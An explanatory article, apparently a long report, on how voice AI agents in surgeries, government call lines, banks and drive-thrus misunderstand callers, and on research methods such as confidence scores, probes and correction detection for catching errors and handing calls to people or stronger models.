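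Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that it trained the agent on a wide range of accents, that callers can ask for staff at any time, and that over 90% of patients report an improvement. Callers could still have to ask for staff several times. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which patients answered, and those who have left the surgery probably didn't. Healthwatch acknowledges that its evidence has the opposite bias, because people mostly contact it when something has gone wrong. Neither source gives the share of calls that Emma failed to understand.

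The practice manager of the Gordon House surgery in West London told the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, that the phone assistant Emma had recorded a patient's name, Peter, as "Pizza". When patients said they needed medication, Emma didn't ask which one, so a receptionist had to call them back. Emma did not detect these errors, and staff caught them only because a person read every message.

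Some patients at Gordon House also learned to force a transfer to a receptionist by repeatedly telling Emma "I don't want to speak to you". So many did this that the phone queues came back, and the surgery gave notice that it would stop using Emma. Making it easy to reach a person doesn't solve the problem if there are too few people to answer. The surgery had been taking 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of its last six new receptionists.

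### Transfers that reach nobody

Social Security had the same shortage on a national scale. In fiscal year 2025, about 25 million calls ended without the caller getting any service. Some callers hung up while waiting, some missed a callback, and others heard a message telling them to try later because every queue was full. The system cancelled any callback that employees hadn't made by the end of the day.

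Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to give the agency her new bank details. She told AARP that she had requested a callback and never got one. Her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. The office of one of her senators finally fixed the problem. AARP doesn't report whether she had spoken to the voice agent first, but she was stuck because the handoff to a person failed.

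The figure that the agency publicised hid much of this. Its "average speed of answer" counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. The inspector general confirmed that the agency had calculated the figure accurately, and also published what it left out:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
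| Average hold for callers who stayed on the line | 51 min | 1 h 40 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 2 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

Callbacks, which were counted as zero-minute waits, outnumbered calls that employees answered directly by more than two to one, so they pulled the average down sharply. In June 2025 the published average was 13.3 minutes, while callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). That month the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the SSA's leadership, made over 50 test calls. More than half never reached a human, mostly because the line dropped while the caller was on hold.

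The agency responded by assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national number from July 2025, and the average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a left-leaning research institute, notes that these employees had only a few hours of phone training and that their usual work suffered. A caller who gets through may still reach someone who can't answer a difficult question.

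Performance has apparently kept improving. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives 5.6 minutes for the whole fiscal year, with no busy messages in its last six months and automation handling 40% of calls. The end of busy messages is a real gain, since 29% of callers got one in March 2025. The speed of answer is harder to judge. If callbacks still count as zero minutes, many people could be waiting a long time despite the 0.6-minute average. The agency's two statements also give different baselines for 2024, 34 minutes and 28 minutes.

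A handoff can also fail for purely technical reasons. On the evening of 28 October 2026, US Central time, an outage at a voice provider disrupted AI agents run by the phone company VOXO. For about 45 minutes, some calls dropped or couldn't be transferred to pharmacy staff, according to the company's notice in Pingoru's *AI Agent calls degraded* (2026). Calls that didn't use the AI agent were unaffected. The notice doesn't include the number of failed calls or what those callers needed.

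Surgeries face the same risk because one company often supplies the phone line and another supplies the agent. NHS North East London (2026) advises surgeries to agree with both suppliers beforehand what happens to callers when the agent is down.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing call records

The best-known reversal over a voice agent reveals the least about what the agent did. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 90 job cuts. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that these included 45 customer service roles the bank planned to replace with a voice bot on its inbound enquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported.

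Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says call volumes were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then admitted that its assessment had been flawed, apologised, and said the roles "were not redundant", according to The Market Online. Affected workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The bank also began reviewing its internal processes.

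The case can't be matched to any of the three faults, because neither the bank nor the union has described a single call. Customers may have called back after wrong answers, which would point to undetected errors. They may have asked for a person straight away, or the bot may have worked as intended while calls rose for an unrelated reason. The bank also didn't say that it had withdrawn the bot. The case does show that the bank misjudged how many people it needed to back up the bot. If the cuts had gone ahead while calls were rising, more transferred callers would have ended up in a queue.

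### Phone assistants: from Duplex to medical questions

Google built its Duplex assistant with people ready to take over. Duplex phoned restaurants to book tables for its users, in a voice that many listeners took for human. In *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (New York Times, 2019), Chen and Metz reported that, according to Google, people placed about 25% of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of those the software began, so a person took part in roughly 36% of all calls. In the reporters' own tests, people made three of the four successful bookings.

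In those accounts, Duplex had none of the staffing trouble that Social Security or Gordon House had. But like the drive-thru figures, the percentages don't show who noticed the problems.

Assistants such as Siri could not pass a question to a human. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues studied the possible health risks in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018). They gave 54 people medical questions to ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words. Each participant then said what they would do based on the answer, and the team judged how much harm that action could cause.

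Participants completed 168 of 394 tasks, or 43%. Of those, 49 led to an action that could have harmed a patient, and 27 to one that could have caused death. One participant told Siri about taking the strong opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 pm. It should have given a warning or suggested asking a pharmacist, because mixing alcohol with opioids can stop a person's breathing.

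Siri mistook a question about safety for a request for an alarm, and the error went undetected. The tasks that participants couldn't complete were frustrating but less dangerous, because a person who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. The experiment used invented situations and mostly inexperienced users, so its figure of 27 potentially fatal actions in 168 is not an estimate of how often such actions occurred in people's homes.

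Murk, Goralnick and colleagues later found that assistants still handled emergencies poorly. For *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (2023), they asked four assistants eight questions about resuscitation. Only nine of the 32 replies suggested calling the emergency services, the closest a phone assistant comes to a handoff. Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their assistants around large language models, so these results describe older products. More recent tests, including Ray and colleagues' work on accents, have focused on customer service calls.

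For medical calls, an average score is a poor guide. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes that clinicians decide in advance which failures are critical, and that good results elsewhere can't make up for one of them. In its example, an imagined follow-up call in Somali after surgery, the agent misses a warning sign. That failure could keep the agent out of use however well it did on average. The scheme, which nobody has tried with patients yet, also requires that a person can realistically take over when the agent recognises a risk.

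## Detecting a misunderstanding from one utterance

When Social Security's agent matched a caller's question to the wrong stock answer, it apparently had no signal that the match was poor. Such a signal is most useful before the agent replies, while it can still hold back a wrong answer or order. An agent that has heard only one utterance can use six signals. Several of them work on tokens, the words or pieces of words that these models process.

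| Signal | Input | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each word | The recogniser's probability for each token it chose | Almost none |
| Disagreement among transcripts | Several candidate transcripts of the same audio | A wider search by the recogniser |
| Next-token entropy | Probabilities for every possible next token | Almost none |
| The model's stated confidence | The audio and the model's drafted answer | One more pass through the model |
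| Disagreement among sampled answers | Often ten answers to the same question | The time to generate them |
| Probe | The model's hidden states | About 0.05 seconds |

Researchers usually grade these signals by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks failures above successes. With an AUROC of 0.8, a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 80% of the time. A signal that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

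### Scores from the speech recogniser

A recogniser gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of the token it picks is the usual confidence score. In the wings order, "fifty" would score 0.52, which is a useful warning. The warning can disappear when the software combines the tokens into one score for the whole utterance. Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, a design for emergency call centres, use this formula:

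confidence = exp[(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ)]

N is the number of tokens, and P(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the audio and the tokens before it. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an order has nine tokens at 0.99 and "fifty" at 0.52, it scores 0.93, far above the design's cut-off of 0.7, even though the quantity is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Taking the lowest probability instead gives 0.52. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the same choice when combining scores for short slices of audio into a word score. The minimum reacts strongly to a single uncertain slice, while the mean is more balanced. For a quantity or an address, the minimum is safer.

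A speech recogniser's word confidence scores are only moderately good at finding its errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and found AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.87. Amazon's recogniser tied for the highest AUROC. For every 100 words it got wrong, its confidence scores flagged about 56, along with about 52 correct words. A live agent would probably do worse, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each transcript after seeing the errors. The best cut-offs averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another, so a company that changes supplier would need a new cut-off.

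Heavy noise makes high confidence scores less reliable. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 400 sentences mixed with speech-like noise at 29 levels. In moderate noise, Whisper made more errors, but its confidence stayed reasonably well calibrated. Once the noise was at least three times as powerful as the speech, 11% of all tokens were wrong but scored above 0.7.

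Huo and colleagues then trained a small classifier to find suspicious tokens and lower their confidence scores. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.6 percentage points to 3.6. But the scores were hardly better at separating right tokens from wrong ones. The equal error rate, at which the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected, fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Recalibration therefore makes confidence scores more accurate on average but gives the agent little help in choosing which word to question.

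A recogniser gives no confidence score to a word it drops. Kuhn and colleagues therefore had to leave 7,489 missing words out of their analysis, and *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System* (2023) traced utterances with high confidence but low accuracy to dropped words. In the freight test, the recogniser dropped "five hundred" but could still have given "eighteen thousand" a high score, because it got both of those words right.

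Alternative transcripts offer a second check. If a recogniser's best candidates differ only in the number of wings, the agent can identify the uncertain word. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (2019) found that comparing candidates from different recognisers requires calibrated confidence scores. In its tests of nine recognisers that Apple had used for Siri, choosing the transcript with the highest raw confidence usually increased word errors. With calibrated scores, combining the recognisers beat the best single one in every trial.

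The right word is often missing from all the candidate transcripts, though. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) examined the five top-ranked transcripts of speech recorded by distant microphones. Always picking the most accurate of the five would have removed only 28% of the errors in meetings and 27% at dinner parties. The agent can still treat disagreement among the candidates as a sign that something is wrong, but it often can't find the correction among them.

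Entropy uses the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of only the chosen one:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A 52/48 split between "fifty" and "fifteen" has an entropy of almost 1 bit, while a 99/1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Entropy takes almost no computation, but it misses most errors. Parashar and colleagues compared scoring methods, each set so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were real errors. In the meeting recordings, entropy caught 4% of the erroneous tokens, while a scorer they trained caught 32.5%.

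The trained scorer also uses the recogniser's internal states, including those for stretches of audio that produced no words, so it can estimate whether something is missing. It was trained on pairs of distant and close-up recordings to predict which errors would disappear with clearer audio. Those are the errors for which it is worth asking the speaker to repeat themselves. The scorer rates each token as it appears, although the recogniser uses up to a second of later audio to produce it.

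### Scores from the model's answers

A speech language model may have no transcript to score, which leaves its answers and internal states as evidence. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared several methods on three open models that take in audio. The simplest method is to sample ten answers and average how improbable the model found each one. It had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.72 on four general tests of audio understanding. One weakness is that it treats differences in wording as doubt, so "fifteen" and "you ordered fifteen wings" count as different answers.

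Semantic entropy removes that weakness by grouping answers with the same meaning. A separate language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and puts them in the same group only if both do. The method then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over groups:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of group c. If seven of ten samples mean fifteen wings, three mean fifty, and each sample counts equally, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten mean fifty, the entropy is zero, even though the caller wanted fifteen. On the same four tests, semantic entropy reached 0.67 to 0.84. Generating ten answers before speaking is a lot of work for a voice agent that has to reply within a few seconds.

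A model can also judge its own answer. Kuan and colleagues gave each model the audio and its answer, asked whether the audio supported the answer, and allowed only "true" or "false". The confidence score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". This method did nearly as well as semantic entropy on the general tests but was erratic on unanswerable questions and sounds that weren't in the recording. Audio Flamingo 3's judgments of its own answers scored 0.89 on one of those tests and 0.44, worse than chance, on another.

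*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of text models in African languages, found extra calibration error on one benchmark when models stated their confidence as a percentage. The study could not establish whether the models reported their confidence badly or whether asking for a percentage changed which answers they chose.

Most of the tests by Kuan and colleagues had a limited set of possible answers, unlike an open conversation. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) found that uncertainty signals still predicted errors when models answered freely, and that scores based on whole answers remained more reliable than others. But even a good signal helps only if the fallback is better than the original answer. When Kuan and colleagues switched models to step-by-step reasoning whenever uncertainty was high,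 accuracy fell on one benchmark for all three models, because the longer reasoning was worse than the quick answer.

### Questions that the recording can't answer

The Social Security callers asked questions the agent had no suitable answer for. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) tested whether two systems could detect such questions. Each system received recorded passages and written questions, some of which the passages didn't answer. One system, the speech language model Qwen2-Audio, worked directly from the audio. The other, a cascade, used Whisper to transcribe the passage and a text model, Qwen2.5, to answer. The team ran both with a plain instruction, and again with one telling them to say so if the audio lacked the information.

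The experiment began with 100 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice. When told it could abstain, Qwen2-Audio answered 17.5% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused 61.7% of the answerable ones. The cascade answered only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. It looked as if the audio contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart, but Qwen2-Audio was failing to use it.

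A test using recordings of 40 human readers gave a different result. Of its 376 questions, 235 were unanswerable, though crowdworkers had written them to look as though the passage answered them. When told it could abstain, Qwen2-Audio still answered 69.8% of the unanswerable questions and the cascade answered 67.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The cascade also refused 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio. Without permission to abstain, the systems answered 94.0% and 87.2% of the unanswerable questions.

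Both the voice and the questions had changed between the two tests. To separate their effects, the team put the same 214 questions to both systems about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. The last two columns show that controlled comparison:

| Unanswerable questions answered despite permission to abstain | Generated questions, synthetic voice | Crowdworkers' questions, synthetic voice | Crowdworkers' questions, human voice |
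|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Cascade | 2.5% | 11.1% | 65.9% |

The cascade's large lead depended on the synthetic voice, which was easier to transcribe. With human readers, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" as "Can Balik", so the text model judged the passage from a transcript with errors. Qwen2-Audio doesn't use a transcript, and its rate did not change significantly with the voice. It did worse on the crowdworkers' questions, although the passages and their length also differed between the first two columns.

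The experiment traces the cascade's problem to transcription but doesn't show why errors in the transcript make the text model abstain less often. It also used one synthetic voice, people reading prepared text, and models from a single family, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real call. Even so, a company that tests its cascade only with synthetic callers could badly overestimate how well it abstains with real ones.

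Sampling didn't catch these failures. Nesterenko and colleagues drew ten responses from Qwen2-Audio for each unanswerable question, and for 92% of the questions the model either answered all ten times or abstained all ten times. Its answers to a question may still have differed in content, but semantic entropy, which measures differences in meaning, was no better than chance at identifying the questions it would wrongly answer (AUROC 0.506).

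Nesterenko and colleagues got better results with a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the outcome from a model's hidden states (the numbers each layer computes while processing the input). They trained a linear probe to predict, before the first word of the answer, what share of the ten responses would be wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.773 using the layer 16 hidden state at the end of the prompt. Averages of the hidden states over the audio part of the input were useless, which suggests that the signal lies in how the model combines the question with the recording.

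The score of 0.773 may be a little high, since it is the best of 16 versions and only 25 of the 235 questions were ones the model would not answer. The 95% interval runs from 0.671 to 0.863, still above the interval for semantic entropy. The team kept all questions about the same passage together when splitting the data. Otherwise, a probe could score close to 1.0 by relying on the shared audio, and the result would not carry over to new recordings.

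### A probe that decides when to escalate

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local or Escalate?*, used a probe to control a full-duplex agent. They left the speech model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, unchanged and added a formula that estimates the risk that its answer will be wrong:

s(x) = σ(w·φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The input φ(x) joins the latest hidden state in layer 22, an average of recent states and an average over the input. The weights w and the constant b come from 5,228 examples in which another model had labelled MiniCPM-o's answer right or wrong. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a risk between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88.

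The probe reads the hidden states when MiniCPM-o first switches from listening to speaking. With audio input, the median time to get the score was 0.045 seconds, and 5% of scores took longer than 0.104 seconds. If the risk is below a preset threshold, MiniCPM-o keeps talking. Otherwise the agent says that it is double-checking, sends a transcript of the question to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which can search the web, and reads the reply aloud. **The escalation goes to a stronger model, not to a person.**

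The team tested five settings on 240 questions:

| Questions escalated | 0% | 8% | 28% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42.1% | 48.8% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Expected if escalated at random | – | 45.2% | 52.7% | 60.8% | – |
| Mean wait | 1.1 s | 2.2 s | 4.7 s | 6.0 s | 8.7 s |
| Median wait | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 3.5 s | 6.8 s |
| Wait that 5% of answers exceeded | 2.6 s | 7.2 s | 17.6 s | 19.2 s | 22.9 s |

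Accuracy rose from 42.1% to 69.2% when the agent escalated half the questions to a stronger model. Escalating a random half would have added about 19 of those 27 percentage points, and the probe's choice of questions added the other eight. On four outside sets of spoken questions, the same setting raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 83.2%, compared with 76.0% for random escalation.

At the 50% setting, questions that MiniCPM-o answered itself took 1.2 seconds on average, but escalated ones took 10.6 seconds, mostly because of GPT-5.5. The escalated average is far beyond the four-second limit used in the freight test, and the agent spoke only one holding phrase before going silent. These times run from the end of the question until the first answer audio is ready on the server. They leave out the holding phrase, network delay and the time a live agent needs to detect that the caller has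 finished.

Some people accepted the delay when it got them a better answer. Thirteen participants held 16 pairs of live conversations, with each pair comparing an agent that escalated at the 50% setting with one that didn't escalate. They preferred escalation in nine pairs, preferred the faster agent in three and had no preference in four. The benefit came from questions about current information, where participants preferred escalation in six of nine pairs and had no preference in the other three. On simple facts, they preferred each version in three pairs and had no preference in one.

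He and colleagues also tried simpler, more obvious ways to choose. Next-token entropy at the same moment had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58, perhaps because the first word of a reply can be easy to predict even when the fact that follows is wrong. They also had a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini, rate the difficulty of each transcribed question without special training. Across three sets of questions, accuracy was 77.3% with this model and 80.8% with the probe, and the model added 0.64 seconds to answers that didn't need escalation.

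The results support using a probe to detect likely wrong answers, but they do not show that it would identify which calls to hand off to a human. The probe learned to predict MiniCPM-o's errors on general questions, many of which GPT-5.5 could answer. A caller may instead need a worker who can change a booking or hear an unclear name again.

### Mishearing and not knowing

A voice agent can mishear a customer, for example by taking "fifteen" as "fifty", or it can hear correctly and not know the answer, as when a customer asks whether the wings contain sesame and the agent has no allergen list. Asking the customer to repeat the sentence may fix the first problem but not the second. Word confidence, alternative transcripts and entropy in the recogniser can reveal only mishearing, because the recogniser can transcribe the sesame question correctly and with high confidence even when the agent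 has no allergen list.

Signals from the answering model can detect some types of failure better than others. He et al. sorted MiniCPM-o's failures by type and tested a probe that reads the model's internal states. Its AUROC was 0.89 for errors of perception and 0.81 for specific but wrong answers, which made up about 70% of failures. For slips in multi-step reasoning it was 0.47, near chance. A model may make such a slip only after it has started to answer, when the probe has already given its score. Reading the states two chunks of speech later raised the average AUROC on the outside questions from 0.755 to 0.791, but by then the agent has begun speaking.

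Much of what this probe detects seems to be a lack of knowledge. He and colleagues trained a version on typed questions, where mishearing is impossible, and it still reached 0.76 on 200 new human recordings. However, *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* reports that removing the recording weakened other signals much more than removing the question did.

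An agent can't tell from a single risk score whether it misheard the caller or doesn't know the answer. It could reasonably also check the recogniser's confidence in key words. Low confidence suggests mishearing, while high confidence with a high probe score suggests that the agent doesn't know the answer. None of these studies tested that combination, and it would miss errors like the stray "ok" in the freight test, which the recogniser got right.

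### Whether confidence is less reliable for some accents

Recognisers make more errors with some groups of speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent recogniser, made 8.5 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 2.8 for white speakers. For the largest Whisper model, the figures were 10.3 and 9.4, too close to establish a difference. These figures don't show whether confidence scores were also less reliable for Black speakers, or whether accent caused the gap.

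When the phone assistant Emma can't understand a patient's Yorkshire accent, the outcome depends on whether its confidence falls as it mishears her. If it falls, she has to repeat herself more often than other patients, but the surgery can detect the trouble. If it stays high, Emma accepts the wrong words. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) gives two measures that would reveal these problems when a system uses one confidence cut-off for everyone: how often it goes ahead for each group, and how accurate it is when it does.

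There is little direct evidence on confidence scores. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023) found similar average confidence for most speech sounds in native and non-native children. The averages for "b" were 97.1 and 96.7, but the gap was wider for "aw", at 95.1 and 88.1. Averages can't show whether the low scores fell on the sounds that the software got wrong.

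*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* found that, for written questions, a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well in African languages than in English. On one benchmark, the gap almost disappeared when the English questions were hard enough to bring English accuracy down to the same level. Most of the gap remained when the questions compared were equally difficult in English. It's therefore unclear from the study whether the confidence scores were weaker in the African languages or the questions were harder for the model in those languages. A study of spoken accents would face the same ambiguity.

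Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that confidence scores become less reliable as recognition errors increase. Speakers whom recognisers often mishear therefore probably get less reliable scores, but none of these studies tests this for accents. Parashar and colleagues warn that their system may interrupt such speakers more often and say they have not measured this.

Galbraith and colleagues propose moving a call up the queue for a human dispatcher when the speech recogniser's confidence is low, especially if the caller also sounds distressed. They expect people in the Caribbean to shift towards creole under stress, which would lower the recogniser's confidence. They have not yet tested the design on Caribbean emergency calls. It depends on confidence falling when the transcript is wrong, and Whisper's overconfidence in heavy noise shows that this can't be taken for granted.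 If the recogniser turned a calm caller's creole into fluent, harmless-looking English and gave it a high confidence score, the call could stay in the ordinary queue.

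## Detecting a misunderstanding from the course of the conversation

An agent that misses an error in a single utterance often gets another chance to catch it when the caller responds. The caller may repeat the request, say "no" or ask for a person. The agent's version of the request may also conflict with a menu or customer record, or the order may stop advancing. These signs can reveal mistakes that confidence scores for individual words would miss, such as when a McDonald's agent added a Diet Coke ordered in the next lane.

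### How callers correct a machine

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) describes people restating a request in other words, correcting the other party directly, or starting over. A direct correction helps an agent most because it usually contains the right answer. Repetition is easier to detect than correction. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of typed chats, counts a message as a repetition if its similarity to any earlier message is at least 0.72.

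Short answers are harder to interpret this way. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues studied a booking system whose users averaged about three words per turn (*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, 2024). Users who said "no" repeatedly were often just turning down appointment times, and every detection method the researchers tried had trouble with these long negotiations. A "no" may also be meant for someone else in the room. A request for a person is easier to recognise, but some callers make one before the agent could have misheard anything.

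*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) examined how people sound when they correct a machine. Thirty-nine students phoned TOOT, an experimental train information system, and 672 of their 2,328 turns were corrections. Corrections lasted 1.2 seconds longer on average than the same speakers' other turns. They were also louder, reached a higher pitch and followed a longer pause. The researchers heard exaggerated articulation in 52% of corrections but only 12% of other turns. Corrections were also slightly slower, though that difference was not statistically significant.

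People exaggerate their speech to help a listener understand a correction, but the spoken dialogue system TOOT misrecognised 70% of exaggerated corrections and 52% of the others. The usual explanation is that recognisers were trained on ordinary speech, so stretched and heavily stressed words matched their models poorly. That can't be the only cause, because 41% of the misrecognised corrections didn't sound exaggerated. TOOT also had no grammar for corrections, so if it asked for a city and the caller went back to correct the time, it couldn't recognise the reply.

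The average error tended to rise with repeated attempts, from 43% for the first correction in a chain to 57% for the second and 63% for the third. Along the chain, callers spoke at a higher pitch, more slowly and slightly more softly, so an agent that relies on shouting to detect a problem could miss a caller on the third attempt.

Litman and colleagues then trained a program to identify corrections. It misclassified 15.7% of turns, compared with 25.7% for a simple rule that treated every turn after a rejected one as a correction. It found 71% of the corrections, and three-quarters of the turns it flagged were corrections. A version that used only information from the recogniser did about as well, so an agent can look for corrections without analysing the caller's tone.

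Modern recognisers handle ordinary speech far better than older ones did, but speaking style still affects their accuracy. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech for current streaming systems, but four of them left out 26% to 32% of whispered words in a small test. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) found that slowing synthetic speech slightly reduced Whisper's errors overall, but its transcriptions of the difficult words were further from the correct ones. A caller who slows down to correct a word may therefore make that word harder to recognise, though neither study tested real corrections.

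### Checking the request against the world

An agent can detect some errors without any reaction from the caller. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, specifies the allowed and disallowed values for each input and a condition for each tool call. A restaurant could reject items not on its menu, in addition to using the quantity cap that would have caught the 18,000 cups of water. A surgery could compare a caller's name with its patient list, which would probably have caught "Pizza".

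A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not what. If no account matches a number, the agent may have misheard a digit, or the caller may have read from an old letter. Passing the check proves even less, because a misheard value can still be valid. If the agent hears "fifty wings" instead of "fifteen", both are possible orders. A misheard account number can also belong to another customer, so the agent should compare a second detail, such as a date of birth, before it changes anything.

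The check also needs to block the action, which the check in the freight test failed to do when GPT-Live made an over-limit offer. A restaurant's order system, for example, can reject an impossible quantity regardless of the language model's output.

### When the task stops advancing

*Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) proposes a "Stalling Index" for conversations in which software gathers information. The index rises when the software keeps asking about the same category within a short period, the exchanges stay similar in meaning, and the answers add little new information. It isn't designed to identify the cause of the stall. The Mountain Dew order would have raised the index quickly.

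Measuring what the agent has learned also helps when a caller keeps refusing appointment times. Three refusals in a row are progress if each rules out a different time, but the conversation has stalled if the agent keeps offering a time the caller has already refused.

The coding agents in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) already use a cruder rule. They receive a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row, and the run ends after eight identical failures. A phone agent can't wait that long, because 97% of the AT&T calls described below lasted five exchanges or fewer, so a second failed attempt is a more useful warning.

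### A six-turn order

Suppose a customer wants fifteen wings and a cola. The agent mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" with high confidence and treats every later mention of an item as an addition to the order.

| Turn | What the customer does | Order afterwards | Evidence from the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for fifteen wings | 50 wings | None |
| 2 | Asks for a cola | 50 wings, 1 cola | One drink with fifty wings is unusual |
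| **3** | Sees the screen and answers "Anything else?" with "No, fifteen wings" | 65 wings, 1 cola | **"No", the same item again, and a number that sounds like the recorded one** |
| 4 | Repeats "fifteen wings" | 80 wings, 1 cola | The same request twice in a row |
| 5 | Says sharply, "Just fifteen wings and a cola" | 95 wings, 2 colas | The whole order repeated, and the first sign of anger |
| 6 | Gives up and says "That's all" | 95 wings, 2 colas, sent to the kitchen | The customer never accepted the quantity |

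Each turn looks acceptable on its own. Fifteen wings is an ordinary request, "no" is a normal answer to "Anything else?", and "That's all" sounds like agreement. Even a limit of 100 wings would not block the order.

Turn 3 is the earliest point at which a monitor could have had good reason to flag the error. The single drink at turn 2 was only a hint, since the customer might have been collecting food for a party. At turn 3, the monitor could have compared the new request with the existing order and found two similar-sounding quantities for the same item.

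A better order system would also have limited the damage. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asks to transfer 50 euros and then says "No 40". The paper's system treats the second request as a change to the current transfer unless the language model marks it as a new one. With that default, turn 3 would have replaced fifty wings with fifteen.

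### Predicting trouble from the first two exchanges

A monitor can also combine many weak signals. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002) tested this on 4,692 calls from AT&T customers to "How May I Help You", a system that handled requests such as calling-card calls and billing credits. A human agent monitored every call and could take over.

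The team labelled a call problematic if the customer hung up, the human agent took over or the system completed the wrong task. About 33% of calls met this definition. The labels were imperfect because a caller might hang up to look after a crying child and some human agents intervened sooner than others.

The predictor used information that the system recorded automatically:

- From the recogniser, it took the words, their number, the length of the utterance and any keypad presses.
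- The language-understanding software supplied its confidence in each of 15 possible tasks, the gap between the top two, and signs that the request was inconsistent or had changed.
- The dialogue manager, which chose what to say next, supplied running counts of repeated questions and confirmations.

A separate classifier used these records to estimate whether the system had understood each utterance. The predictor then learned if-then rules from 3,825 calls, and the team tested it on the other 867. An exchange is a system turn followed by the caller's reply.

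| Accuracy | First exchange | First two exchanges | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 67.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| All automatic features | 70.1% | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| Automatic features not tied to AT&T's tasks, plus estimated understanding | 69.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| All automatic features, plus human labels of understanding | 75.6% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

The often-cited gain of 13.2 percentage points is from 67.1% to 80.3%. The first exchange added little, probably because it held only the greeting and the opening request. By the second exchange, the system had the caller's reply to its first response. One learned rule predicted trouble if the system had probably misunderstood that reply and had recognised no more than seven words in it, even though it lasted at least 2.3 seconds.

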